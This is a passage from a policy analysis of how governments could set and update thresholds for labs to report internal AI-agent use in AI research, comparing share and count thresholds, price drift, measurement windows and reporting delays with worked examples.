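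Inspectors can check a count against the agents' logs and, if the lab buys AI services, against its bills. A lab that runs its own models on its own chips has no such bills, but the chips limit how many agents it can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses a limit of this kind to estimate how many agents the world could support. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production, and calculates how many chips could be built and how many agents they could run. A regulator could use similar arithmetic to rule out labs whose hardware could not reach the threshold. This would not expose a lab that had plenty of chips and under-reported its use, so inspectors would still need the logs.

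METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment to the US government on its planned AI Action Plan, contains an early version of the idea. METR recommended that the government prepare to require reports of "training runs and deployments above some threshold of scale" if circumstances warranted it. It gave no number and did not say how to measure the scale of a deployment. For training runs, it wanted thresholds that would cover systems likely to advance the frontier and exclude routine activity. For research automation itself, METR suggested asking leading labs for a ratio, such as their research spending on compute compared with labour, rather than a count.

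### How the units drift

The amount of work that a fixed threshold represents changes over time. If a new model does in one hour what an older one did in four, a lab can do four times as much work before it reaches a threshold of a million agent-hours. The quality of the work also improves. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An hour or an instance of the best agent is therefore worth more than it was a year earlier.

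Token use per task has risen with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that these models raised token consumption faster than the price per token fell. A lab that switched to them would move closer to a fixed token threshold even if it completed the same tasks.

The number of instances a lab can run on the same hardware depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, relays Li's estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 30 to 60 million agents at once using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion, more than 30 times as many, using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lab could get below an instance threshold by replacing many weak agents with a few strong ones, which a regulator would not want to encourage.

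New hardware runs more agents for the same amount of compute, so compute is a less stable unit than it looks, even though the operations themselves don't change. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares this growth in capacity for running agents with 2.6-fold growth in raw compute. That works out at about 1.8 times as much agent capacity per unit of compute after a year.

A threshold set in money may go out of date fastest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Suppose a lab must report if its agents' work costs more than $500,000 a month, and its current work costs $1 million a month. If that cost fell steadily at the same rate, the lab would drop below the threshold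 in a little over three months without reducing its use of AI, and after a year the same work would cost about $77,000 a month. To still be spending $1 million a month by then, the lab would have to do 13 times as much work.

The result of this calculation depends on how price is measured. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Zhu, using posted prices for 3,208 models, found that the price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year and the quality-adjusted price by about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling.

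| Measure of price | Cost a year later of work that costs $1 million now |
|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye: newly reached performance | $13,000 |
| Roodman and Bye: average | $77,000 |
| Roodman and Bye: performance reached two years ago | $213,000 |
| Zhu: adjusted for quality | $482,000 |
| Zhu: same model | $905,000 |
| Zhu: per completed task | $1 million |

The 13-fold figure assumes that the lab always switches to the cheapest model that can do the work. A lab that instead gives its researchers each new frontier model, along with harder tasks, may spend more. A lab would fall below a dollar threshold if its agents kept doing the same work for less money.

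A threshold in dollars also needs a set of prices. OpenAI values its researchers' usage at API prices, which it sets itself. A model that a lab keeps for internal use has no API price, so the rule would have to specify another way to value its usage, perhaps by the cost of the chips.

### What happened to fixed compute lines

Some AI laws already use an absolute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute, to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (DATUREX, *Art. 51 AI Act*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

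By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it believed were below that line but could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though the 2030 figure could be anywhere from 61 to 528 depending on investment and how many companies could afford such models. The central projection has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be about a tenth the size of the largest run 18 months later.

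Counts of the models that now exist are much less reliable. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's line within months. But labs rarely publish their training compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie 2026) reports that outside estimates can be off by a factor of up to 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. An error that large exceeds the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26. Regulators may receive the true figures from labs, but independent researchers can't check whether either line still separates frontier models from the rest.

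As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold. But raising it can exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover, because better training methods get the same performance from less compute. A threshold of a million agent-hours could become outdated in the same way. If agents' hours grow at other companies as they have at OpenAI, a total that is unusual now could become common among ordinary software firms, while the most efficient labs do important research with fewer hours.

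The EU has been slow to revise its threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The French lab Mistral had two models just above the threshold on Epoch AI's list, at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have put both below it, along with nearly every other model for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a procedure for rebutting a model's designation. An argument against revision is that companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

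### Keeping a count up to date

A legislature could index the threshold so that it moves automatically with a published measure, much as some countries adjust tax bands for inflation, but choosing the index would be difficult. After three years, a $1 million threshold would fall to $455 if it followed Roodman and Bye's average, and to about $112,000 if it followed Zhu's quality-adjusted index. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from a 3.23-fold annual fall on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. The choice of tests within an index also matters. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A company just above the threshold would have a strong incentive to challenge the formula.

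A deeper problem with indexing to the price of a fixed amount of work is that work only a few labs can afford in one year may be routine three years later. Doing that much work would then no longer be a useful sign that a lab has automated its research. A $455 threshold, for example, would cover almost anyone who uses AI for programming.

Scheduled reviews would let officials weigh several measures and ask whether the original amount still matters. But if costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall 169-fold between reviews two years apart. Each review also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby, and it can end without a decision. The legislature could make the threshold expire unless renewed, but a deadlock would then leave no threshold in force.

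Another remedy is to weight agent-hours by the capability of the model:

weighted hours = (hours of model A × weight of A) + (hours of model B × weight of B) + …

If a lab's agents run for 600,000 hours on a model with a weight of 1 and 100,000 hours on a model with a weight of 5, the weighted total is 1.1 million, compared with 700,000 unweighted. Weighting accounts directly for faster and better models, and it would have registered a shift between models like OpenAI's in August, when it moved chips away from Astra. But the regulator would need a source for the weights. A rise of 14 points on the Capabilities Index does not translate into a number of extra hours, and two items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* are reasons for caution about writing such an index into law. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method, and two weeks later it reported that the index's top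 two models had failed to meet its standard for an employee on real tasks. A model that a lab has not released would also need a score, and the lab might have to produce that score itself. Counting only successful tasks would avoid the need for weights. OpenAI thinks success rates could be more useful than simple totals, but says they are complex to develop and validate.

Finally, the legislature could state the purpose of the threshold and delegate the number to an agency. An agency can act faster than a parliament, though the European Commission's hesitation over the compute threshold suggests that it may not. Staffing could also limit the agency. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models on 2 August. Updating a threshold takes fewer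 people than evaluating models, but the agency needs to know how much labs of all sizes use AI, and labs below the threshold don't report. It would have to survey those labs from time to time, or it would be adjusting the threshold using figures only from labs already above it.

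## Which sizes of lab each threshold catches

Whether a share or a count is the stricter test depends on how much work a lab does in total. Suppose a lab must report when its agents supply more than a share s of all hours worked, or when they work more than T hours a month. If people and agents together work W hours, the share threshold allows s × W agent-hours and the count threshold allows T. The two are equally strict when s × W = T, which gives the break-even size:

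break-even size = T ÷ s

With s = 50% and T = 1 million agent-hours a month, the break-even size is 2 million hours a month of human and AI work. The share threshold is stricter for labs below that size, and the count threshold is stricter for labs above it. A lab with a total of 100,000 hours reaches the share threshold at 50,000 agent-hours, a twentieth of the count threshold. A lab with a total of 10 million hours reaches the count threshold at 1 million agent-hours but wouldn't reach the share threshold until 5 million.

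Headcount is easier to picture than total hours, which include the agents' own hours and so grow as a lab adds agents. A lab exactly at both thresholds has a million agent-hours and a million human hours a month, the work of 6,250 people at 160 hours each. As labs add agents, those with fewer than 6,250 people reach the share threshold first, while larger ones reach the count threshold first. For other thresholds, the dividing headcount is T × (1 − s) ÷ (s × 160), where T is the count threshold in agent-hours a month and s is the share threshold as a fraction of total hours.

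### Four illustrative labs

The four labs in this table are fictional. Each person works 160 hours a month, and the thresholds are again 50% and a million agent-hours.

| Lab | Researchers | Human hours | Agent-hours | Agents' share | Over the share threshold? | Over the count threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4,800 | 43,200 | 90% | yes | no |
| B | 2,000 | 320,000 | 1,280,000 | 80% | yes | yes |
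| C | 20,000 | 3,200,000 | 2,000,000 | 38% | no | yes |
| D | 200 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 38% | no | no |

Lab A runs the equivalent of 60 agents around the clock, two for each researcher. Lab C uses 46 times as many agent-hours, but its 20,000 people still do most of the work, so it falls below the share threshold. Lab B is over both thresholds, by a wider margin on share. With its present staff, it would reach the 50% share threshold at 320,000 agent-hours, and the count threshold is about three times that.

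Labs C and D have the same share because each uses 100 agent-hours per person. Any share threshold low enough to cover Lab C also covers Lab D, even though Lab C's agents do 100 times as much work. The next table shows how the results change with s and T.

| Share threshold | Count threshold | Break-even size (hours) | Labs over the share | Labs over the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000,000 | 3,333,000 | A, B, C, D | B, C |
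| 50% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | A, B | B, C |
| 85% | 1,000,000 | 1,176,000 | A | B, C |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 | A, B | C |
| 50% | 40,000 | 80,000 | A, B | A, B, C |

If a legislature raised the share threshold to 85% to keep up with the industry, the threshold would still catch Lab A but would no longer catch Lab B, which has 1.28 million agent-hours. The dividing headcount also falls quickly as the share threshold rises, from 6,250 people at 50% to 694 at 90% and 329 at 95%. At 95%, even a medium-sized lab would reach a million agent-hours before it reached the share threshold.

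Lowering the count threshold to 40,000 would cover Lab A, but it would also cover any company with more than 400 people who use agents as much as Lab D's staff. Lab D's use is modest, at less than one agent per person during working hours.

Whether idle time counts can matter as much as the level of either threshold. Suppose the agent-hours in the first table include idle sessions, and agents are idle about 80% of the time, as Claude sessions are at Anthropic. If only active time counted, Lab B would have 256,000 agent-hours and a share of 44%, below both thresholds. Lab C would drop to 400,000 agent-hours, and only Lab A, with a share of 64%, would still have to report.

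### Whether a small automated lab matters

Lab A is the hard case, because it is highly automated and very small. If its agents cost $22.50 an hour, as those in Anthropic's safety project did, it spends about $970,000 a month on them, or $11.7 million a year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest went on experiments.

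A lab with many agents and few chips may have more ideas than it can test. How much this holds it back depends on whether the agents' labour can substitute for compute. For example, agents might choose experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the ratio of research compute to staff, as wages rose relative to the price of compute, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour the lab adds, and at 0 the lab needs compute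 and labour in fixed proportions.

Their two models give opposite answers. One measures compute in raw operations and estimates an elasticity of 2.58. The other measures compute by how many experiments near the size of the latest AI models a lab can afford, and estimates −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell steeply over the period, while experiments near the size of the latest AI models became more expensive as those models grew.

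Suppose a lab like Lab A starts with labour and compute in balance, each with equal weight, and agents then multiply its labour by ten. Its research effort rises about 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise if the elasticity is zero.

Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research compute and assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. They warn that both results could be wrong if the true fraction changed much over time. They also co-authored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. Their earlier study is therefore weaker support for a compute limit than people sometimes assume.

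Other sceptics doubt that automated research would speed up progress much, even at a large lab. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disputes the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research. Chan and colleagues cite it for the claim that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress.

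Some discoveries are also worth less to small labs, because they save less compute in small training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year on a small scale. Over three years, that is a gain of about 16-fold at the frontier and 3.4-fold for small runs. A lab that can run only small experiments might even discard a good idea because its benefits don't show up at that scale.

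On the other side, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, software improvements could speed up further improvements enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest, and that there is a good chance compute would not slow an acceleration until its late stages.

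Evidence from the past few months has not settled the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They compare that threshold with the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported. The company's models gained 16 points after February 2025, so the rise is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

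Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true return may be further below the requirement. But they also think the return is rising. As one sign of this, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

A model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more favourable to acceleration. It holds the number of researchers and chips fixed, and acceleration requires a return above 1 on each of two kinds of AI improvement. The first is becoming able to do more kinds of research task, and the second is doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. The result depends heavily on efficiency.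 Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, and it occurs in 85% of those where it improves fastest.

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the automated researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and training, where sceptics expect the bottleneck, so the 49% figure does not address their objection.

Tadepalli doesn't apply the model to small labs, but the equations imply that a small lab could meet the condition for acceleration as well as a large one, because the condition doesn't depend on how many researchers or chips a lab has. Starting from the same technology, a lab with a hundredth of a large lab's researchers and chips would go through the same stages 100 times more slowly. If parallel research involves so much duplication that 100 times the effort brings only ten times the progress, the small lab would be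 ten times slower.

So even if Eth and Davidson are right, Lab A is unlikely to start a rapid acceleration by itself. Oversight is a better reason to want a report from it, because each hour of human attention at Lab A has to cover nine hours of agents' work, compared with four at Lab B and well under one at Lab C. The harm that poor oversight could cause depends on how capable Lab A's models are.

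### How far smaller developers trail the leaders

The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights became public in November.

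Other measurements mostly give longer lags.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | combined index, December 2026 | 93 days (about 3 months) |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on long tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests may therefore understate the lag. These comparisons all leave out models that closed labs haven't released, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the figures show.

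The Chinese company Z.ai is a better guide to the effect of size than Amazon, which is one of the largest companies in the world, or open-weight developers in general, which are not necessarily small. Denain and Wu report from Z.ai's stock market filing that it spent $216 million on compute for research and development between mid-2024 and mid-2025, about a twenty-third of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Z.ai now makes the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in Barry's comparison, so a company can evidently stay within about half a year of the leaders in one important field on a small fraction of their budget. But Z.ai spent about 18 times what Lab A would spend on its agents.

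Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. These labs can invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and probably the best researchers. They can also copy existing methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A third option is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab approach the leaders' general abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow set of abilities.

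This makes missing Lab A less harmful for a regulator, but not harmless. By the time Lab A's models gain a general ability, larger labs will probably have had it for months, and those labs may already have told the government about it. But a 30-person lab that works only on finding software vulnerabilities could be close to the frontier in that narrow field, and reports from large general-purpose labs would not cover its safeguards. The lag could also grow. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may widen their advantage as they run more of the best models on their own research, and they can stop others from distilling those models by not selling access to them.

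### The burden on small firms and the risk of false alarms

Any company could easily produce some of the figures in a usage report. The capital share needs only ordinary accounts, and Chan and colleagues note that personnel departments already hold headcounts. Even a 30-person company has a payroll and computing bills. Agent-hours take more work, because somebody has to collect the logs and separate research from everything else. Chan and colleagues judged feasibility for frontier companies, which have finance and infrastructure teams to do this.

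Suppose a report takes one person a month to prepare. That is 3.3% of the month's human hours at Lab A and 0.05% at Lab B, so the burden is 67 times heavier for the smaller lab. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, so the report would cost around $29,000. Lab A could bear that cost more easily than the lost staff time, since it spends more than 30 times as much on its agents each month. One report a year would be a nuisance, but one every month would permanently take up a thirtieth of Lab A's staff.

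The burden also depends on what the report has to contain. A short notice with a contact name, the models in use and a description of the research might take a day. A full account of safeguards would take far longer, and hosting outside evaluators, as Anthropic plans to do, would seriously disrupt a lab of 30 people. A short notice seems proportionate for a lab of this size. The government would learn that the lab exists and how it works, and officials could ask for more if the research looked dangerous.

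A larger problem is that a share threshold can catch companies that have no reason to report. A programmer who keeps one agent busy throughout the working day adds 160 agent-hours a month to 160 human hours. If everyone at a software firm works this way, agents account for 50% of the hours, and with two agents each they account for 67%. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 47% of developers reported using AI tools daily. If the threshold applied to every company's programming, it would cover many firms that make accounting software or run online shops.

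Suppose there are 10,000 small software firms and 20 AI labs, and a fifth of the firms exceed 50%. The agency would receive 2,000 notices from the firms and at most 20 from the labs. At $29,000 each, the firms' notices would cost about $58 million, and the labs' at most $580,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a notice from one of the labs helps the government prevent a serious accident. To justify the cost of the labs' notices alone, preventing the accident would have to be worth more than $580 million. With the software firms included, the figure rises to about $59 billion, although their notices add nothing to the chance of preventing it. The agency's staff would also have to find the labs' notices among the firms'.

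A legislature could reduce these false alarms by counting only work on AI itself. It could use Chan and colleagues' definition of research headcount, which leaves out staff who build products on top of existing AI systems. Most ordinary software firms would then have no research hours to report. Some borderline cases would remain. If three programmers at an insurance company adapt an open-weight model and keep six agents running around the clock, agents supply 90% of the hours on that project, the same share as at Lab A. A minimum amount of research could exclude them, but it would have to be low enough to still cover Lab A, which has only ten times as many hours.

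A count threshold of a million agent-hours produces almost no false alarms among small firms. A 30-person company would need more than 1,000 agents running continuously to reach it. But a bank with 10,000 programmers would reach it at 100 agent-hours per programmer, the same rate of use as at Labs C and D. Like a share threshold, a count threshold therefore needs some limit on which companies or work it covers. A minimum revenue or amount of training compute could exclude the bank or the online shops, depending on which is used, but it would probably exclude Lab A as well.

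## Fast-growing labs and the timing of reports

Lab D has 200 researchers and uses 20,000 agent-hours a month, so it is below both thresholds. But its agent-hours could grow 50-fold in two very different ways.

| Lab D | Researchers | Agent-hours a month | Agents' share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 20,000 | 38% |
| Staff and agents grow 50-fold | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 38% |
| Only the agents grow 50-fold | 200 | 1,000,000 | 97% |

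The top two rows have the same share, so a lab that hires as fast as it adds agents can multiply its AI labour without reaching a 50% threshold. Internal use's share of compute also stays constant if training and customer use grow as fast as internal use. The bottom two rows have the same count, so a lab can reach a million agent-hours by automating more of its research or just by growing.

Which threshold gets the middle row wrong depends on what the government wants to know. If it cares about the volume of AI research, it should hear from a lab that does 50 times as much, and the share threshold misses that lab. If it cares about human control, the count threshold produces a false alarm, because little has changed. Agents still work less than an hour for each hour of human work, compared with 31 hours in the bottom row.

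### How long a lab takes to reach a threshold

If use grows at a steady rate, the time left before a lab reaches a count threshold is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present use)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before a lab reaches the threshold. A lab that uses 250,000 agent-hours a month needs two doublings to reach 1 million, which takes six months if its use doubles every three months. Raising the threshold to 4 million adds two doublings, or six months. If use doubled every month, the lab would reach the higher threshold only two months after the lower one.

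A high threshold is therefore a poor substitute for one that can be revised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses.

For a share of labour, the formula works on the ratio of agent-hours to human hours. (It doesn't work on the percentage, which can't keep doubling.) Hiring slows the ratio down. If agent-hours double every *a* months and human hours every *h* months, then

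doubling time of the ratio = 1 ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*h*)

If agent-hours double every three months and staff hours every twelve, the ratio of agent-hours to staff hours doubles every four months. A lab with a ratio of 1 would take nearly 13 months to reach a ratio of 9, where agents account for 90% of all hours, compared with nine and a half months if it hired nobody. If staff hours also doubled every three months, the ratio would stay at 1.

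OpenAI's ratio was below 1 before June 2026 and 3.1 by mid-August. It doubled at least 1.6 times in two and a half months, so the doubling time was at most about a month and a half. If OpenAI had reported quarterly, at the end of May and the end of August, the ratio would have more than tripled before the government saw the second report.

Growth then slowed. Pistillo and colleagues give a ratio of 5.7 for November, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months since August. Extrapolating the summer's growth would have given a ratio of about 12.

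### How fast the leading labs are growing

Other measures of OpenAI's internal use also show very short doubling times. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' use at API prices and fits trend lines that can change slope partway through. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that output tokens for the median active user in the research department were 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

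Customer use and compute have grown more slowly. Revenue is a rough guide to growth in customer use, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. OpenAI told investors that its data centre capacity had tripled in a year to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

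| What is growing | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' agent use, at API prices | mid-2026 | about 1 month |
| Output tokens of OpenAI's median researcher | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.2 months |
| OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work | June to mid-August 2026 | at most 1.5 months |
| The same ratio | August to November 2026 | about 3.5 months |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | January to August 2026 | about 4 months |
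| OpenAI's data centre capacity | 2025 | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | since 2024 | 9 months |

At the leading labs, then, a false alarm caused by size alone looks like the less likely error for now. The table has no row for staff, but OpenAI's ratio already allows for hiring because it divides by human hours. Even if the research staff had been doubling every year, hiring would explain less than a quarter of the doublings in agent-hours between August and November, and the rest would come from more agent work per person.

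For a rougher comparison with customers, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. That is far less than the growth in the median researcher's tokens, but counting users leaves out any increase in how much each one uses Codex.

A company-wide count is more likely to mislead. Between November and June, median use rose 32-fold in OpenAI's customer support department and 13-fold in its legal department, and little of that work is AI research. The evidence also comes mostly from one very large lab. A start-up that grows from 30 to 300 researchers in a year may well resemble the middle row of Lab D's table.

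Internal AI use can't keep growing faster than a lab's compute, because agents run on chips. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If that use doubled every month while total research compute doubled every six months, the share would reach 100% in less than four months. Growth in the agents' compute must therefore slow to roughly the rate at which the lab adds chips. The agents' share of compute would then level off while agent-hours kept rising, and missing growth would become the more likely error for a threshold based on share.

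Growth at these labs also comes in jumps. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's agent use stayed at about $150 to $165 a day into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that researchers had gained access to a new model. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer was flat until 2025, when it began to rise as Claude started to run code itself. The rise steepened in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer.

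Labs also add compute in large blocks. Quartz (2026) reports an agreement that will give Anthropic about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027, two and a half times what the company reported for 2025.

### Measurement windows

A lab that grows in jumps can be above or below the same threshold depending on the measurement period. Suppose a lab's agents work 20,000 hours a day until 10 July, when its researchers get a new model. The researchers run 80,000 agent-hours a day for the next ten days and then settle at 30,000. The threshold is a million agent-hours a month, or about 33,000 a day, counting every month as 30 days.

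| Window | Highest result, as a monthly figure | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the last day of each quarter | 900,000 | no |
| Calendar-month total | 1,300,000 | yes, in July |
| Peak day | 2,400,000 | yes, from 11 July |
| Average over the past year | 933,000 | no |

The snapshot misses the burst because of its date. A snapshot taken on 15 July would have shown 2.4 million. A lab that knows the date can also keep a large project out of the snapshot by postponing it a few days.

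A threshold based on peak use gives the earliest warning but the most false alarms, since a single day of heavy testing can cross it. Averaging over a year removes most of this noise but delays reports from labs that grow steadily. If use doubles every three months, the average over the past year is 38% of the latest month's total and crosses the threshold about four months after the monthly total does. If use doubles every month, the delay is only about two and a half months, but by then the lab is using six times the threshold amount.

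A monthly total is a reasonable compromise, but it can miss a burst that spans two months. Suppose the burst had fallen on the last five days of July and the first five of August, and the lab had then returned to 20,000 hours a day. Each month would total 900,000 hours, below the threshold, although the lab had used 1.2 million agent-hours in 30 days. A rolling 30-day total would catch this, and a lab that meters its agents daily can compute one easily.

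### Reporting delays

A report reaches the government only after the measurement period has ended and the lab has had time to file. If a lab's use passes the threshold just after a period begins, the delay is the whole period plus the filing time. The table shows the lab's use when the report arrives, as a multiple of the threshold, if growth continues at the same rate.

| Time from crossing to report | Doubling every month | Every 1.5 months | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
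|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month (notice within 15 days) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 months (monthly figures, 30 days to file) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 months (quarterly figures, 30 days to file) | 16 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In the meantime, officials are unlikely to notice by themselves that a lab has crossed the threshold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of the signals that let outsiders observe a public release.

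Reporting delays would matter far more if research sped up sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that returns to research stay at their central estimates and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, slows progress. A quarter would then bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Even if research doesn't speed up this much, OpenAI's figures for the summer are a good argument against quarterly reporting.

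### Triggers based on growth

One remedy is to require a report when use grows by a set amount, such as doubling within three months. If Lab D's agent-hours doubled every three months, the lab would report at the end of the first quarter instead of after 17 months, when they reached a million. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider limits on how far AI capabilities may increase in a given period. A growth trigger for internal use is a milder version of this idea, since the lab would have to report its growth but not limit it.

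The main objection to a proportional threshold is noise. Agents may run many more tests in the weeks before a product launch, and a new cluster of chips can double a lab's capacity at once. A recovery can also look like growth. If a lab's use falls from a million agent-hours to 400,000 during an outage and then returns to a million, it has more than doubled without any net increase. Comparing each month with the highest earlier month, rather than the previous month, would exclude recoveries. A minimum of perhaps 100,000 agent-hours would exclude teams that go from one agent to four. Neither change would exclude launches and new clusters, where the increase is real and the lab may have to explain it.

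A growth trigger can also miss a large increase that is spread evenly over several quarters. OpenAI's ratio rose by 84% between August and November, just short of doubling. Four such quarters in a row would multiply it more than 11-fold. The legislature would therefore still need a fixed threshold alongside the trigger.

### Advance notice

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, acknowledges that many of its metrics show only automation that has already occurred, and that there may be much less time to act by the time they look worrying. A rule could instead require a lab to notify the government when it expects to cross the threshold within 90 days. Labs already plan this far ahead for compute. For example, Blockport reports that OpenAI gave investors a projection of its capacity a year ahead.

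Forecasts of agent use are less reliable. At the summer's growth rate, OpenAI's ratio would have reached 10 by early November, so the company would have given notice of a crossing that did not happen. In early July, the median researcher's spending was flat, and there was little sign that it was about to quadruple. A lab knows when it will give its staff a new model, so it should be able to do better than a trend line, but the government can't easily check what a lab expected. Penalties for failing to forecast a crossing would encourage labs to file notices constantly, and without penalties a lab could always say that the growth had surprised it.

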